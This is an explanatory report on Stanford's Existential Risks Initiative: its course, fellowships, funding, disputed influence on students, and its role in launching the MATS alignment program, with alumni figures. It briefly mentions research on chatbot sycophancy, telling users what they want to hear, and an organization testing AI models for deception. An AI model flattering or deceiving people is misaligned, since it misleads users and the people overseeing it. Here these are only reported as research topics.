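# The Stanford Existential Risks Initiative: what its programs and alumni contributed to AI safety

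## What SERI is and what it set out to produce

The Stanford Existential Risks Initiative (SERI) is a Stanford University program that teaches students about threats to humanity's survival and pays some of them to research those threats. It launched on 15 May 2020 and is part of the Center for International Security and Cooperation (CISAC), a Stanford research center on security policy. Its directors are Stephen Luby, a professor of medicine who specializes in infectious diseases, and Paul Edwards, a senior research scholar at CISAC. The Stanford Daily's *Stanford Existential Risk Initiative tackles global threats* (2020) reported at the launch that Edwards had worked on climate change for 30 years and before that mainly on the role of computers in nuclear war.

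SERI covers four risks: nuclear war, pandemics, artificial intelligence, and environmental damage, including climate change. Its founders did not design it as an AI safety program. It is known in AI safety largely because its student organizers started MATS in late 2021. MATS, which later became a separate organization, trains researchers in AI alignment, the part of AI safety concerned with making AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend.

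### What counts as an existential risk

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. "Global catastrophic risk" is a looser term that also covers disasters from which humanity would recover. A pandemic that killed hundreds of millions of people but did not destroy civilization would be a global catastrophe but not an existential one. SERI has tended to use the terms interchangeably. In its call for applications to SERI's 2026 summer fellowship, CISAC defines both as risks that could cause the collapse of civilization.

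In practice, the organizers often used the stricter meaning. Luby and Edwards were teaching a course on extinction when COVID-19 arrived, and they declined to treat it as an extinction risk. Luby told The Stanford Daily that the worst cases short of extinction were losses of science, art and literacy "with no hope of recovery."

SERI also applied the strict meaning when deciding which students to fund. In an early guide for fellowship applicants, it asked for projects that would make extinction or permanent collapse slightly less likely, and warned that a topic merely related to climate change or AI was not enough. A study of the worst outcomes that climate models imply for solar geoengineering was in scope, but a study of climate change and health in California was not. Applicants had 500 words to give a research question, a method, their main doubts, and an argument that the work would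 reduce the risk of catastrophe.

### Who founded it

One of the two accounts of SERI's origin is that it grew out of "Preventing Human Extinction," a course that professors Luby and Edwards taught together. Founders Pledge, a charity that advises entrepreneurs on their giving, gives this account in *Stanford Existential Risks Initiative*, as does the Stanford Daily in *THINK 65 examines paths to human extinction* (2020). The Stanford Daily also reports that Luby wrote to Edwards in the summer of 2017 to propose the course, Edwards accepted within half an hour, and they first taught it in spring 2019.

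The other account comes from Stanford's effective altruism (EA) group, part of a movement that tries to find and do what helps others most. Stanford EA's *Meet the Team* credits the founding of SERI to Kuhan Jeyapragasan, who led the group while finishing a master's degree in computer science, "and Stanford EA members." The group uses the page to recruit new organizers, so it has a reason to emphasize its students' role.

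The two accounts are compatible as long as neither side claims sole credit. Luby's version at the time of the launch includes both. The course drew more interest than the professors expected, and then, as Luby recalled to The Stanford Daily, someone from effective altruism, "maybe Kuhan," got in touch. So did Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), the main funder of work on global catastrophic risks. Two days after publication, the newspaper amended its article to say that Jeyapragasan had designed SERI with others, and the editors noted that Jeyapragasan had not linked the professors to Open Philanthropy's money.

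The professors provided the subject, the course and a place inside the university, while the students did much of the design and organizing. The Stanford Daily reported in June 2020 that SERI had around 20 undergraduates, some from the course and some from Stanford EA. This overlap makes it harder to say what SERI deserves credit for, because Stanford EA was already trying to interest the same students in the same problems.

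### The programs as designed

The course "Preventing Human Extinction" (THINK 65), part of Stanford's first-year curriculum, came first. The instructors expected 40 students in 2019 and got almost 100, according to Stanford News' *Stanford course on human extinction and cognitive biases strikes a chord* (2020). About 100 took it the next year. The spring 2020 syllabus, *Preventing Human Extinction* (Edwards and Luby, 2020), scheduled two lectures and two discussion sections a week for four units of credit.

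Much of the teaching dealt with why people find extinction hard to think about. One obstacle is availability bias, the tendency to give more weight to whatever comes readily to mind. No one has experienced a nuclear winter, so the instructors assigned fiction alongside the academic reading to make one easier to picture. They also argued against "silver bullet" solutions and taught students to look for many partial measures instead. Each student researched how one threat might come about and then how to mitigate it. Edwards told Stanford News that the course was designed never to discuss a problem without its possible solutions. One student, Vinjai Vale, said that taking the course as a freshman had led to an interest in the technical and regulatory problems of AI. The instructors hoped for this effect, but the evidence here is one student's account in an article by the university's own news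 service.

The summer fellowship takes fewer students, who each spend 10 weeks full time on a research project with a mentor. The mentor may be a professor, a postdoctoral researcher or an industry expert. For the first summer, in 2020, SERI offered undergraduates stipends of $7,500 and planned to fund 10 to 20 projects. Most of the first applicants wanted to work on subjects other than AI. Jeyapragasan told The Stanford Daily that the proposals dealt with nuclear policy, bioengineering and, most of all, climate change.

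Eligibility has changed several times, and this affects who counts as a SERI alumnus:

- In 2020 only Stanford students could apply.
- SERI (2021) opened the fellowship, by then fully virtual, to the whole world. The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), a research center at Oxford, was not running its own summer fellowship that year, and its staff helped to run SERI's.
- SERI (2022) moved the program to Berkeley, in person. It was looking mainly for undergraduate and graduate students but let anyone apply, and it offered international applicants remote places because it could not help with visas.
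- By 2025 SERI was again taking only Stanford students.

For 2026, CISAC set the stipend at $8,000 and required fellows to work full-time on campus, attend weekly seminars, and finish with a poster and a presentation. The listing showed 164 applications after the deadline. SERI fellows from 2020 and 2026 were therefore Stanford students, but those from 2021 and 2022 may have had no tie to Stanford beyond the fellowship.

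The discussion groups took less time. Founders Pledge listed four in 2021: one on existential risks and the social sciences, one introducing AI safety, one on biosecurity that SERI ran with Cambridge University, and one on *The Precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord's book about existential risk. Students could join one to see whether the subject interested them before committing a summer to it.

SERI also holds conferences. Speakers at the April 2021 conference included Stuart Russell, a prominent AI researcher, and Rose Gottemoeller, who negotiated the New START nuclear arms treaty. SERI lists further conferences or symposia for every year from 2023 to 2026. Russell and Gottemoeller were both on the 2026 program again, and the other sessions covered AI and geopolitics, biodefense, energy and public opinion. SERI has kept its four-risk scope rather than narrowing its agenda to AI.

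### The money

Open Philanthropy was supporting this work by December 2019, five months before the launch. It made its core grant of $1.5 million over two years in January 2021. Good Ventures, the foundation that funds most of Open Philanthropy's grants, described the purpose as student education about global catastrophic risks in its notice *Stanford Existential Risks Initiative*. The professors planned to spend the money on fellowships, research, career development, a speaker series and faculty support. Open Philanthropy later added $630,000 in general support.

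The fellowship received separate grants through the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, a charity that handles money and administration for university research groups. The first was $210,000 for stipends in May 2021, according to Good Ventures' *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative*. Open Philanthropy followed it with $400,000 for the fellowship, a grant that Longterm Wiki's *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative* (2026) dates to June 2022.

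The four grants total $2.74 million. Other funders gave much less. EA Forum's *Stanford Existential Risks Initiative*, an entry on the effective altruism movement's main discussion site, records two gifts by June 2022: the Survival and Flourishing Fund gave $125,000, and Effective Altruism Funds gave $60,000. The leadership also depended on one donor. Edwards had no tenured post at Stanford, and Founders Pledge was looking for donors to give $100,000 a year toward Edwards's salary and another $100,000 a year for a postdoctoral fellow.

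### From student interest to a career

The programs form what people in the field call a talent pipeline, the sequence of courses, fellowships and first jobs that leads people into a line of work. A first-year student takes the course or joins a reading group and decides that existential risk is a real problem. The student then spends a summer on a project and finishes with a piece of research, a mentor who can write a reference, and friends with the same interest. These help with the next application, for a doctorate or a first job, and some of the students who get that far make reducing existential risk their career.

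Jeyapragasan explained the reasoning behind this in an interview with the career advice organization 80,000 Hours. Persuading someone to switch to more useful work takes far less time than the roughly 80,000 working hours in a career, so an organizer who succeeds even a few times can do more good than by working on the problem directly. On this view, university is the best place to try because it gathers many talented people who have not yet decided what to do with their lives.

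Jeyapragasan added the condition that the others must switch "counterfactually," meaning that they would not have done so without the program. If a student would have gone into AI safety anyway, the organizer's work at most got them started earlier. The multiplier therefore depends on the share of students whose plans changed because of the program, which an organizer cannot determine from where the students end up.

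Luby had a broader purpose. He told Stanford News that Stanford trains future leaders and that a class could be a way to tell them to take these issues seriously. By that standard, a student who later runs a hospital or a ministry with pandemics in mind would be a success, but a count of careers in existential risk would leave that student out. Founders Pledge had a third aim, which was to build an academic field. Young scholars often put off applied work because their disciplines do not regard it as demanding, and a prestigious postdoctoral post at Stanford might make it more respectable.

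### How to judge the record

Founders Pledge recommended SERI to donors in 2021, when SERI was about a year old. It based the recommendation on the reputations of the two professors and CISAC, the speakers at the first conference, and research by Open Philanthropy, SERI's main funder. None of this measured student outcomes. The recommendation was also not fully independent, because Founders Pledge relied on Open Philanthropy's judgment and had received unrelated grants from it, which it disclosed.

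The recommendation is more useful as a forecast. Founders Pledge thought it plausible that SERI would persuade students to give all or part of their careers to existential risk, and that some would become leading scholars or policymakers. It also thought other top universities might start similar initiatives, because their administrators watch what their peers do. It warned donors that the effects would be slow, diffuse and hard to measure, and that SERI might be only one of many influences on any student's path.

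Part of this can now be checked. Most of the freshmen who took the course in 2019 would have graduated around 2022, so their first jobs and doctorates are visible, although few people become leading scholars in four years. By 2022, initiatives in Cambridge and Switzerland were running similar existential risk fellowships. That loosely fits the prediction of imitation, but it is not evidence that university administrators were copying Stanford.

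Judging how much SERI achieved requires knowing who took part, where they went afterward, what they would have done otherwise, and how much of the credit belongs to SERI. Enrollment and application figures partly show who took part, as long as they separate the Stanford-only summers from the open ones. Learning where participants went requires tracking them for years after they leave.

What the fellows would have done without SERI is harder to establish, partly because of how it chose them. Applicants who could argue in 500 words that a project would lower the odds of human extinction had usually been thinking about the subject already. Selecting such people probably raises the quality of the research. But many of them might have entered the field anyway, so a list of their later jobs would look equally impressive whether or not SERI had influenced their careers.

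Even a real change of plans can be hard to credit to one organization, because it can have several causes. A fellow in 2021 could have learned about existential risk in a Stanford EA discussion, worked with a mentor from Oxford and lived on a stipend from Open Philanthropy. Each of those organizations could count the same career as its own result.

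## What became of SERI's own fellows and organizers

SERI does not appear to have published any record of its alumni's careers. The website menu on its *Stanford Cascading Risk Study* page links to student projects from 2020 and 2021, but not to projects from later summers or a list of alumni. The public evidence consists of some project titles, a survey of the 2022 fellows and the later careers of a few organizers.

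### The research projects

The Stanford Existential Risks Initiative's *Summer 2021 Undergraduate Research Fellowship* lists nine featured projects, four of which concern AI or technology races. Two are about machine learning, one on inferring the goals of several agents from their behavior and the other on learning from users' feedback how to give advice. The other two are about how China makes AI policy and about treaties that countries would have their own reasons to keep. The remaining five cover a bird flu that spreads between people, the safety of engineered microbes, diets for a world with too little sunlight for normal farming, new kinds of ecosystem, and public opinion in India as a source of nuclear risk.

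The list gives titles but no authors, and SERI presumably picked the projects it was proudest of. Founders Pledge mentions two earlier projects, again without naming the people who did them. One studied the "nuclear hotline," and the other tried to forecast the speed of an "AI takeoff," a rapid rise in AI capabilities.

One project can be matched to a paper. *Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning* appeared in September 2021 under the same full title as the SERI project, so it is very likely the fellow's work. Inverse reinforcement learning is a way for a computer to infer what someone wants from what they do. The simplest versions assume that people choose the best action for their goals, so when people make mistakes, these versions treat the mistakes as preferences and learn the wrong goals.

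This is harder with several people, because the best action for each depends on what the others do. The computer therefore needs a "solution concept," a rule for how sensible people behave in a group. The usual choice is a Nash equilibrium, in which nobody could do better by changing only their own behavior. The paper compared ways of relaxing this assumption. It found that looser versions of the Nash equilibrium handle imperfect behavior well, as do methods that update repeatedly while the agents interact. Methods were also more flexible when they modeled how each agent reasons about the others. The paper suggested combining the two families of methods and left a comparison in more complicated settings to later work.

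This is alignment research on a scale that suits a ten-week project. At least one SERI summer probably led to a technical paper, though this doesn't establish whether the author stayed in the field.

### What the 2022 fellows reported

The best evidence about the fellows is a survey that SERI ran in 2022 with similar programs in Cambridge and Switzerland. SERI took 33 of about 325 applicants that summer, and 21 of the 33 worked remotely. It no longer asked applicants for a project proposal. Of the three programs' 78 fellows, 68 answered at least one of the three questionnaires and 50 answered the last.

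The survey asked fellows how likely they were to spend at least five years in a job closely related to reducing existential risk. The average answer was about 80% at the start and did not rise by the end. SERI and Cambridge fellows started out more committed than the Swiss ones.

This is weak evidence that the fellowship turned students toward existential risk, because most of them had turned to it before they started. But people who start at 80% have little room to rise, and a summer of research could help someone get a better job in the field without making them more determined to enter it. The result is also uncertain because the survey could match the first and last answers of only 25 people, who may have differed from those who dropped out.

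Fellows also said what they would have done if the program had rejected them. Common answers were an internship in another field, research or study on their own, and nothing related to a career. So the fellowship probably changed what many of them did that summer, even if it did not change what they hoped to do with their lives.

Fellows gave mixed reports about their research skills. On average, they thought they had learned slightly more than they would have in an academic internship of the same length. But they felt no more comfortable taking on a large research project than before, and a few felt much less comfortable, perhaps because they had found out how hard research is.

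Fellows rated meeting people among the most valuable parts of the programs. Remote fellows finished with about four people they would feel comfortable asking for a career favor, compared with about ten for fellows who had met in person. Nearly two-thirds of SERI's fellows were remote, so most of them probably made fewer of these connections.

How much a program can change its fellows also depends on whom it admits. The Swiss organizers deliberately accepted some applicants who knew little about existential risk, because they expected a larger counterfactual effect. At the University of Chicago, where about two-thirds of the 2022 fellows were new to the subject, organizers saw that fellows came to consider it much more important, and many said for the first time that they intended to work on it.

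All of this concerns the fellows' plans, which they have since had four years to carry out or drop. SERI may know more than it has published. Each of the three programs also assessed its own impact, and Open Philanthropy reviewed the programs when they applied for funding.

### The organizers

Kuhan Jeyapragasan, the SERI organizer with the clearest public record, later founded the Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative, a nonprofit that works with university students on AI safety. Stanford EA credits Jeyapragasan with setting up AI safety programs at MIT and Harvard. Jeyapragasan then left AI safety to work on protecting democracy, first at Movement Labs and now at Civitech.

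Two other organizers, Oliver Zhang and Victor Warlop, helped start MATS. Their work there probably did more to increase the number of alignment researchers than any single summer project did.

Membership in another Stanford group does not by itself qualify someone for this list. Stanford EA's alumni page names one other person, a former AI policy researcher at GovAI and the RAND Corporation, but mentions no role at SERI. Three more entries describe impressive jobs under the heading "Alumni Name," which is placeholder text. Stanford AI Alignment, a student club that began in 2022, is also separate from SERI, and its members may have attended SERI events without being SERI fellows.

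### Similar programs elsewhere

Founders Pledge had hoped that other top universities would follow Stanford's example. The best evidence that anyone did is the wording of the Swiss Existential Risk Initiative's (CHERI's) mission statement. At its launch in 2020, according to The Stanford Daily, SERI aimed to "foster engagement from students and professors to produce meaningful work" that would preserve humanity's future. The entry *Swiss Existential Risk Initiative*, on an effective altruism website, quotes CHERI's aim as "to foster engagement from students, researchers and professors to produce meaningful work" on global catastrophic risks. The two groups are unlikely to have arrived at that wording independently. CHERI also advertised its 2022 fellowship at SERI's conference that February.

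The link to Cambridge is looser. *Announcing ERA* dates the founding of the Cambridge Existential Risks Initiative (CERI) to April 2021, almost a year after SERI's, but does not say that its founders copied Stanford. By late 2022 there were also groups called CHERI, BERI and LERI, and the announcement says the organizers were tired of explaining which was which. They moved the Cambridge fellowship to a new nonprofit called ERA, partly to end the confusion. The programs stayed in touch, and in 2023 Edwards gave ERA's fellows a talk on whether climate change is ungovernable.

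The idea does not seem to have spread the way Founders Pledge expected, through administrators watching their peers. The Swiss program was a project of Effective Altruism Switzerland, and students and full-time community organizers ran the Cambridge one. The people involved already shared funders, conferences and online forums.

The new programs also made each existing one easier to replace. When the Long-Term Future Fund, a grantmaker in the effective altruism movement, considered funding the Swiss program's first summer, it was unsure how many promising students at Swiss universities would otherwise go without a place, since SERI and others already accepted applicants from anywhere. The same doubt applies to SERI from 2021 on. A strong applicant whom SERI rejected could try Cambridge or Switzerland, although Cambridge had about 650 applicants for 24 places in 2022.

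### The dispute over steering students toward AI

In July 2023 the Washington Post reported that wealthy donors were recruiting students to work on "rogue AI." According to the article, Open Philanthropy had spent nearly half a billion dollars building a supply of people for this work, AI safety clubs had appeared on about 20 campuses, and a new fellowship could pay student leaders up to $80,000 a year. The article presented SERI as part of this effort.

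Critics in the article called the movement unscientific and said it distracted from harm AI was already doing, such as racial bias in mortgage decisions. "The conversation is just hijacked," said Timnit Gebru, a former co-lead of Google's AI ethics team.

Edwards shared some of these doubts. He had expected students to worry about surveillance, misinformation and autonomous weapons, and found that some cared more about an AI that might destroy humanity. He thought such a disaster was at least 20 or 30 years away, because too many humans were still involved in running the world's computers. He also objected to how the field checked its work. "There's a kind of alternate universe where the academic world is being cut out," he said. Writers posted drafts on shared forums and revised them in response to comments, which made the papers readable but bypassed expert reviewers.

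Luby took the danger more seriously and had rearranged the AI lessons in their course to make the near-term risks clearer. Luby said nobody had to "drink the EA Kool-Aid" to have genuine concerns. Edwards still thought climate change was the bigger threat, but because of ChatGPT he had come to believe there should be room to think about AI safety. It is hard to accuse SERI of promoting a single view, because one of its two directors was criticizing that view in a national newspaper.

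In the article, Open Philanthropy spokesperson Mike Levine said that biased algorithms deserve a strong response, but that they and the larger dangers both arise because AI systems do not behave as their programmers intended. After publication, an Open Philanthropy staff member wrote that the half-billion figure was fair as a total for eight years, but that less than 5% of it, which would be under $25 million, had gone to student activities such as groups and courses. The $80,000 was the rate for someone who took a year off to organize full-time in an expensive city, and most organizers got far less. One typical club spent about $7,500 a year on food, books, software and a retreat.

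The reply corrects the impression that most of the money went to students. But student programs are cheap and $25 million pays for many of them, so the money could still have changed what students worked on. It is also unclear from the reply whether grants to a university program like SERI counted as student activities.

SERI's own record partly supports the critics. Climate change was the most common subject among the first applicants in 2020, yet AI was well represented in the featured projects a year later. In the 2022 survey, fellows across the three programs most often named AI as the greatest existential risk, and they named climate change less often at the end of the summer than at the start. But AI was already the most common answer when they arrived. Recruitment was itself a kind of steering, since the programs advertised heavily on effective altruism forums and at effective altruism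 conferences, and mostly attracted and chose people who were already worried about AI.

### SERI since 2022

SERI today looks more like an ordinary university program. Its 2026 summer fellowship, again limited to Stanford students, offered fellows a workspace in Encina Hall, where CISAC is based. In 2022, most fellows worked remotely. Projects may be technical, political or philosophical.

SERI's symposium on April 3, 2026 was titled "Emerging Technologies and Existential Risk." SERI scheduled two sessions on biodefense and two specifically on AI. The AI sessions covered geopolitics and large-scale effects on society, with speakers from political science, law and defense policy. No session title mentioned alignment research. The invitation, *2026 Stanford Existential Risks Initiative (SERI) Symposium*, promised visitors a first look at student research.

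Much of SERI's own work since 2022 has been about how risks combine. The title of its 2023 conference proceedings includes "Intersections, Reinforcements, Cascades," and its 2025 symposium had a similar theme. SERI had wanted its early fellows to do narrower projects on worst-case scenarios.

*Announcing the Pivotal Research Fellowship* reported that CHERI, the Swiss program, had renamed itself Pivotal Research and would hold its 2024 fellowship in London. The fellowship covered technical AI safety, AI governance and biosecurity, but no longer nuclear war or climate change. SERI kept all four risks (AI, biological threats, nuclear war and climate change), and a Stanford student who wants full-time training in alignment now has to look elsewhere, most obviously to MATS.

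## How MATS grew out of SERI and how much credit SERI deserves

MATS began as a six-week trial in late 2021. Oliver Zhang and Victor Warlop, who had both worked on SERI's hackathons and summer research programs, organized it. The only mentor was Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher. MATS then stood for "ML Alignment Theory Scholars," where ML means machine learning. When SERI announced the trial that December, it said it wanted to help people move from an introductory reading group to a part-time or full-time job in alignment.

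### The 2021 trial

Zhang and Warlop recruited participants through AGI Safety Fundamentals, an introductory course run from Cambridge, rather than at Stanford. They asked the course's mentors to name promising students and then interviewed those students. SERI paid the people they chose for 10 hours of work a week.

The participants first went through Hubinger's reading list. Each then wrote a clearer explanation of an existing piece of research that Hubinger had picked, and extended its ideas. The piece was usually a post on the Alignment Forum, where much of the field publishes. Hubinger judged the results, and those who passed spent two months on original research into problems from a list he had drawn up.

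This was a sensible test for a program with one mentor. It is hard to explain a result without understanding it, or to extend it without an idea of your own, so Hubinger could check for understanding and original ideas in a single post before committing to two months of supervision.

SERI expected 10 to 15 posts, one from each participant. Ryan Kidd, a participant who was then finishing a physics doctorate in Australia, told the podcast Into AI Safety that the pilot ended up with five people. So probably at least half of those who started the trial did not reach the research stage.

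### Berkeley and London

The second cohort, in summer 2022, was much larger; Kidd remembers about 30 participants. SERI advertised six mentors, who each wrote their own questions for applicants. Fellows began with four weeks of part-time online reading, followed by a two-week "research sprint" to see whether they suited their mentor. Those who did well spent eight weeks in Berkeley. They received $6,000 for the first two stages and $16,000 for the third, with their expenses covered.

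The organizers thought many people could do alignment research but lacked contacts, colleagues, money or a willingness to take risks. They also thought mentors' time was the scarcest resource, so they preferred rejecting a strong applicant to admitting a weak one. This selectivity made the program risky for applicants, including the risk-averse people it was partly meant to help. One reader commented that a driven undergraduate might not apply for a summer program that could end after the sprint, and suggested letting fellows try several mentors in turn.

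For the third cohort, which ran from November 2022 to February 2023, SERI listed 17 mentors. It lengthened the online training to six weeks and offered some fellows a two-month extension after their time in Berkeley, possibly in London.

Kidd was a participant in the pilot, during which he met Zhang and Warlop in Berkeley and told them how he would have run it. They invited him to help organize the next one. He chose the mentors for summer 2022, mostly people whose writing had influenced him or who worked out of the same Berkeley office. He later called this "a very arbitrary way" to shape the future of a field.

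### Who held the money

Open Philanthropy funded the first MATS cohort with $195,000 in November 2021 and the second with $1,008,127 in April 2022. Both grants went to the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI), the charity that already handled the stipends for SERI's summer fellowship.

The third cohort cost far more. Open Philanthropy funded it with $1,538,000 to AI Safety Support, a charity that later paid fellows' stipends, and another $2,047,268 to BERI. Open Philanthropy also gave $457,380 to Conjecture, an AI safety company, for office space and operations in London. It described that grant as following its April 2022 support, so the money was probably for the summer 2022 fellows.

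None of these grants went to SERI. BERI was the fiscal sponsor of MATS, which means it was a charity that received and managed money for a project with no legal organization of its own. BERI says it helps university groups with tasks that are difficult or impossible through the university's own channels, and paying dozens of people from other institutions to live in Berkeley was presumably one of them. In the call for the third cohort, SERI told applicants that "SERI itself cannot provide any funding", and the Long-Term Future Fund was paying the stipends.

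SERI therefore acted more like an organizer than a parent institution. But it did help the program get money. Open Philanthropy described the first MATS grant as a follow-up to its May 2021 support, which had paid for SERI's summer fellows. The funder already knew SERI, and the charity through which Zhang and Warlop sought the grant already worked with SERI. Two students with no organization behind them would probably have found it harder to raise $195,000 for an untested idea.

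Through June 2023, Open Philanthropy gave about $6.9 million for MATS as a SERI program, compared with $2.74 million for SERI's other work.

### How MATS left SERI

The founders left before the program separated from SERI. Zhang left to co-found the Center for AI Safety, and Warlop stayed to help run one more cohort. Christian Smith, who had studied physics at Stanford, joined soon afterward, and he and Kidd have led MATS since then. Kidd was co-executive director from 2022 and became CEO in 2026, and Smith is now chief operating officer.

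MATS dropped the SERI name in the second half of 2023. In June, Good Ventures still listed a grant for "SERI MATS 4.0." By 21 October, Kidd's *MATS Program* described the program without mentioning SERI. According to Good Ventures, the next round of funding, in November, was for a collaboration between BERI and AI Safety Support.

Shortly afterward, in 2024, MATS left BERI's fiscal sponsorship and became an independent charity, according to MATS's *Financial Transparency*. The separation took some months. BERI transferred $1.5 million to the new charity between January and June 2024, and in May Open Philanthropy was still sending money for MATS, $2,381,609, to AI Safety Support. MATS now stands for "Machine Alignment, Transparency, and Security."

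MATS does not appear to have given a public reason for the split, and there is no sign of a quarrel. Most likely, the name no longer described the program. Stanford did not house or fund it, most of its mentors worked elsewhere, and both founders had left. A separate charity could also take large grants directly and employ its own staff.

### Growth since the trial

| Cohort | Fellows | Mentors |
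|---|---|---|
| Pilot, 2021–22 | 5 | 1 |
| Summer 2022 | about 30 | 6 |
| Summer 2023 | 60 | 15 |
| Winter 2023–24 | 63 | 20 or 23 |
| Summer 2025 | 98 | 57 |
| Summer 2026 | 120 | 100 |

Some of these figures are uncertain. The six mentors for summer 2022 are those SERI named when applications opened. MATS said it had 20 mentors in winter 2023–24 but named 23. The summer 2025 numbers are less well documented than the rest, and the summer 2026 numbers are those MATS announced in advance. MATS called the summer 2026 cohort its largest to date in *Summer 2026*.

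MATS scheduled its latest cohort, its first in autumn, for September 28 to December 4, 2026, as part of a move to three fellowships a year. MATS's *Autumn 2026* doesn't give the cohort's size but describes new tracks in biosecurity and in founding organizations. MATS has also started a residency that supports researchers for 6 to 24 months.

MATS counted 446 fellows in total when it was recruiting for summer 2026, and 631 alumni by August 2026. About 155 of those alumni, or about a quarter, took part while the program still had SERI's name, assuming that the third cohort filled the 60 places Kidd says MATS had funding for.

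Admission for fellows was already competitive in 2023. MATS received 461 applications for that summer and 429 for the following winter, and accepted about 15% each time. One mentor in the summer program accepted no one. The supply of mentors has changed more. The organizers planned the 2022 program around a shortage of mentors, but Kidd said that 275 people applied to be mentors for a recent summer and that MATS rejected around 80% of them.

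MATS publishes the donations it receives but not a yearly budget. They total about $6.2 million in cash for 2024 and $20.9 million for 2025, with about 96% of the 2025 money coming from Coefficient Giving and Good Ventures. Donations are a poor guide to a single year's spending. Impala's *MATS Research Inc*, a profile on a site about nonprofits, puts the 2024 operating budget at $2.9 million, which may leave out costs that AI Safety Support was covering. Some of the 2025 money may also be for later years. Longterm Wiki's *MATS Research* lists a two-year grant of $23.6 million from May 2025, although the site marks the entry as having failed a source check. At the start of 2026, each additional fellow cost about $40,800, so a cohort of 120 would cost nearly $5 million at that rate.

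### What SERI supplied and what others supplied

The two people who had the idea for MATS and did the first work on it came from SERI. They had already helped run summer research programs, so they knew how to pay stipends and match students with mentors. SERI also gave them a recognized name. In 2022, prospective mentors and organizers wrote to Warlop at a Stanford address, which may have reassured senior researchers who had never heard of MATS.

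Most of the rest came from outside SERI. The Cambridge course found and taught the first participants. Hubinger chose what they read, what they wrote about and who continued, and the program could not have run without a willing mentor. Open Philanthropy provided nearly all the early money, and BERI provided the legal and financial administration.

Kidd and Smith deserve most of the credit for the growth. MATS calls them both co-founders, which overstates their role in starting the program but fairly credits them with turning a pilot for five people into an organization. They also helped found the London Initiative for Safe AI, a shared office where 16 fellows from the summer 2023 cohort did their extension.

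Kidd thinks MATS lasted partly because it took ordinary management seriously, with a human resources department and a policy for handling complaints and conflicts. He gives more weight to how it chose mentors. MATS worked out how Open Philanthropy made its funding decisions and set up a committee of the same experts to advise on mentors. The interviewer worried that this meant choosing mentors to suit a funder. Kidd disagreed, and said that MATS had chosen mentors without consulting Coefficient Giving for at least two and a half years, though he conceded that the two had conferred more in the early days. By his account, then, some of the credit for MATS's judgment belongs to the funder and its advisers.

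### Would MATS exist without SERI?

MATS would not have developed the way it did without SERI. MATS's founders met the people they needed, learned to run programs and gained access to a funder through SERI. Kidd joined through the pilot, so without it he might not have led a program like MATS.

It is less clear that Zhang and Warlop needed SERI in particular. They could have approached Hubinger through Stanford's effective altruism group, or applied to the Long-Term Future Fund on their own. They needed experience, a modest grant and an organization to receive it, and in 2021 they had all three at SERI. SERI probably saved them months but wasn't essential.

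SERI also quickly became less important to MATS. By the end of 2022, MATS had its own leaders, 17 mentors and several funders. If SERI had closed that winter, MATS would very likely have continued under another name, as it did a year later.

### Would someone else have started it?

A similar program would probably have appeared anyway. The Cambridge course was producing graduates who wanted a next step, and Open Philanthropy was looking for ways to grow the field. Kidd recalls that in the summer of 2022 everyone was getting their projects funded. In winter 2023–24 Constellation, an AI safety office in Berkeley, ran the Astra Fellowship at the same time as MATS. Some MATS mentors said they would otherwise have mentored for another program, and at least one fellow would have gone to Astra.

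But Astra is imperfect evidence of what would have happened without MATS, because by then MATS had spent two years showing that short mentored fellowships could work. Constellation set its stipend at the rate MATS had chosen, and former MATS staff later helped relaunch Astra.

Kidd also says that few of the field-building projects launched around 2022 survived. He has an interest in making MATS sound exceptional, but if he is right, a replacement for MATS might well have started on time and then shut down.

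Two years after the trial, mentored places in alignment research were still scarce outside MATS. At the start of the winter 2023–24 program, MATS asked fellows what they would most likely be doing if MATS did not exist. Only 13% expected to be doing alignment research with a mentor, while 24% expected to do it without one and 21% expected to be doing non-alignment work at a technology company. These are guesses by people who had just been admitted, but they suggest that other programs could not have taken most of the cohort.

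Kidd argues that MATS should be compared with a world in which junior researchers move to a research hub and hope that a mentor answers their emails. That comparison may be right for judging what one more cohort adds, but it overstates SERI's contribution, because over several years someone else would probably have noticed the same gap and tried to fill it.

The best estimate is that a program like MATS started one or two years earlier because of SERI. If Astra would have opened when it did even without MATS, the head start was about two years and covered the first 155 or so fellows, some of whom would have found another way into the field. If Astra depended on MATS's example, the head start was longer and SERI deserves more credit.

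## Where MATS alumni went and how far the figures can be trusted

MATS says that 75% of alumni who graduated before 2026 now work in AI safety, and that about 10% of all alumni have co-founded an AI safety startup that is still active. These figures come from its website and calls for applications, where it has an obvious reason to present itself well, and it publishes little about how it arrived at them.

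### The latest totals

The figures below come from MATS's call for summer 2026, its call for autumn 2026 and its call for winter 2027.

| Call | Alumni | Publications | Citations | Share working in AI safety or security |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 2026 | 446 | 150+ | 7,400+ | about 80% |
| Autumn 2026 | 527 | 200+ | 12,300+ | 80% of those who graduated before 2025 |
| Winter 2027 | 631 | 215+ | 17,000+ | 75% of those who graduated before 2026 |

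On its homepage, *Advance your career in AI alignment & security*, MATS gives slightly higher counts of more than 220 papers and 19,000 citations.

The share of alumni working in the field fell from 80% to 75% when MATS began to include people who graduated in 2025. These graduates had had less time to find jobs than earlier ones, so MATS may not have become worse at placing people. MATS also describes the 75% inconsistently, as a share of "alumni" on its homepage and of those who graduated before 2026 on its application page.

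The citation total is hard to interpret because MATS appears to count every citation of a paper that a fellow worked on, and much of that research might have happened without MATS. One paper featured on the homepage, a 2023 study of sycophancy (chatbots' tendency to tell users what they want to hear), has 19 authors, and MATS lists one of them, Meg Tong, as its fellow.

### Organizations and careers from the SERI years

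The first four cohorts, from the 2021 pilot to summer 2023, took part while the program still had SERI's name. Their alumni founded several organizations:

- Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behavior. Its CEO, Marius Hobbhahn, was in the winter 2022–23 cohort.
- Timaeus, which studies how AI systems develop during training. Its director, Jesse Hoogland, was in the same cohort.
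- The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group. Its founder, Thomas Larsen, took part in summer 2022 and again that winter, and now works at the AI Futures Project.
- Leap Labs, which already existed by May 2023.
- Cadenza Labs and PRISM Eval, whose founders answered a survey of these four cohorts.

MATS also lists Simplex, Theorem Labs, Atla AI, Workshop Labs and Watertight AI among more than 30 alumni initiatives, and its residency call adds Resolution. Neither list gives the founders' cohorts, so these organizations can't be credited to the SERI years.

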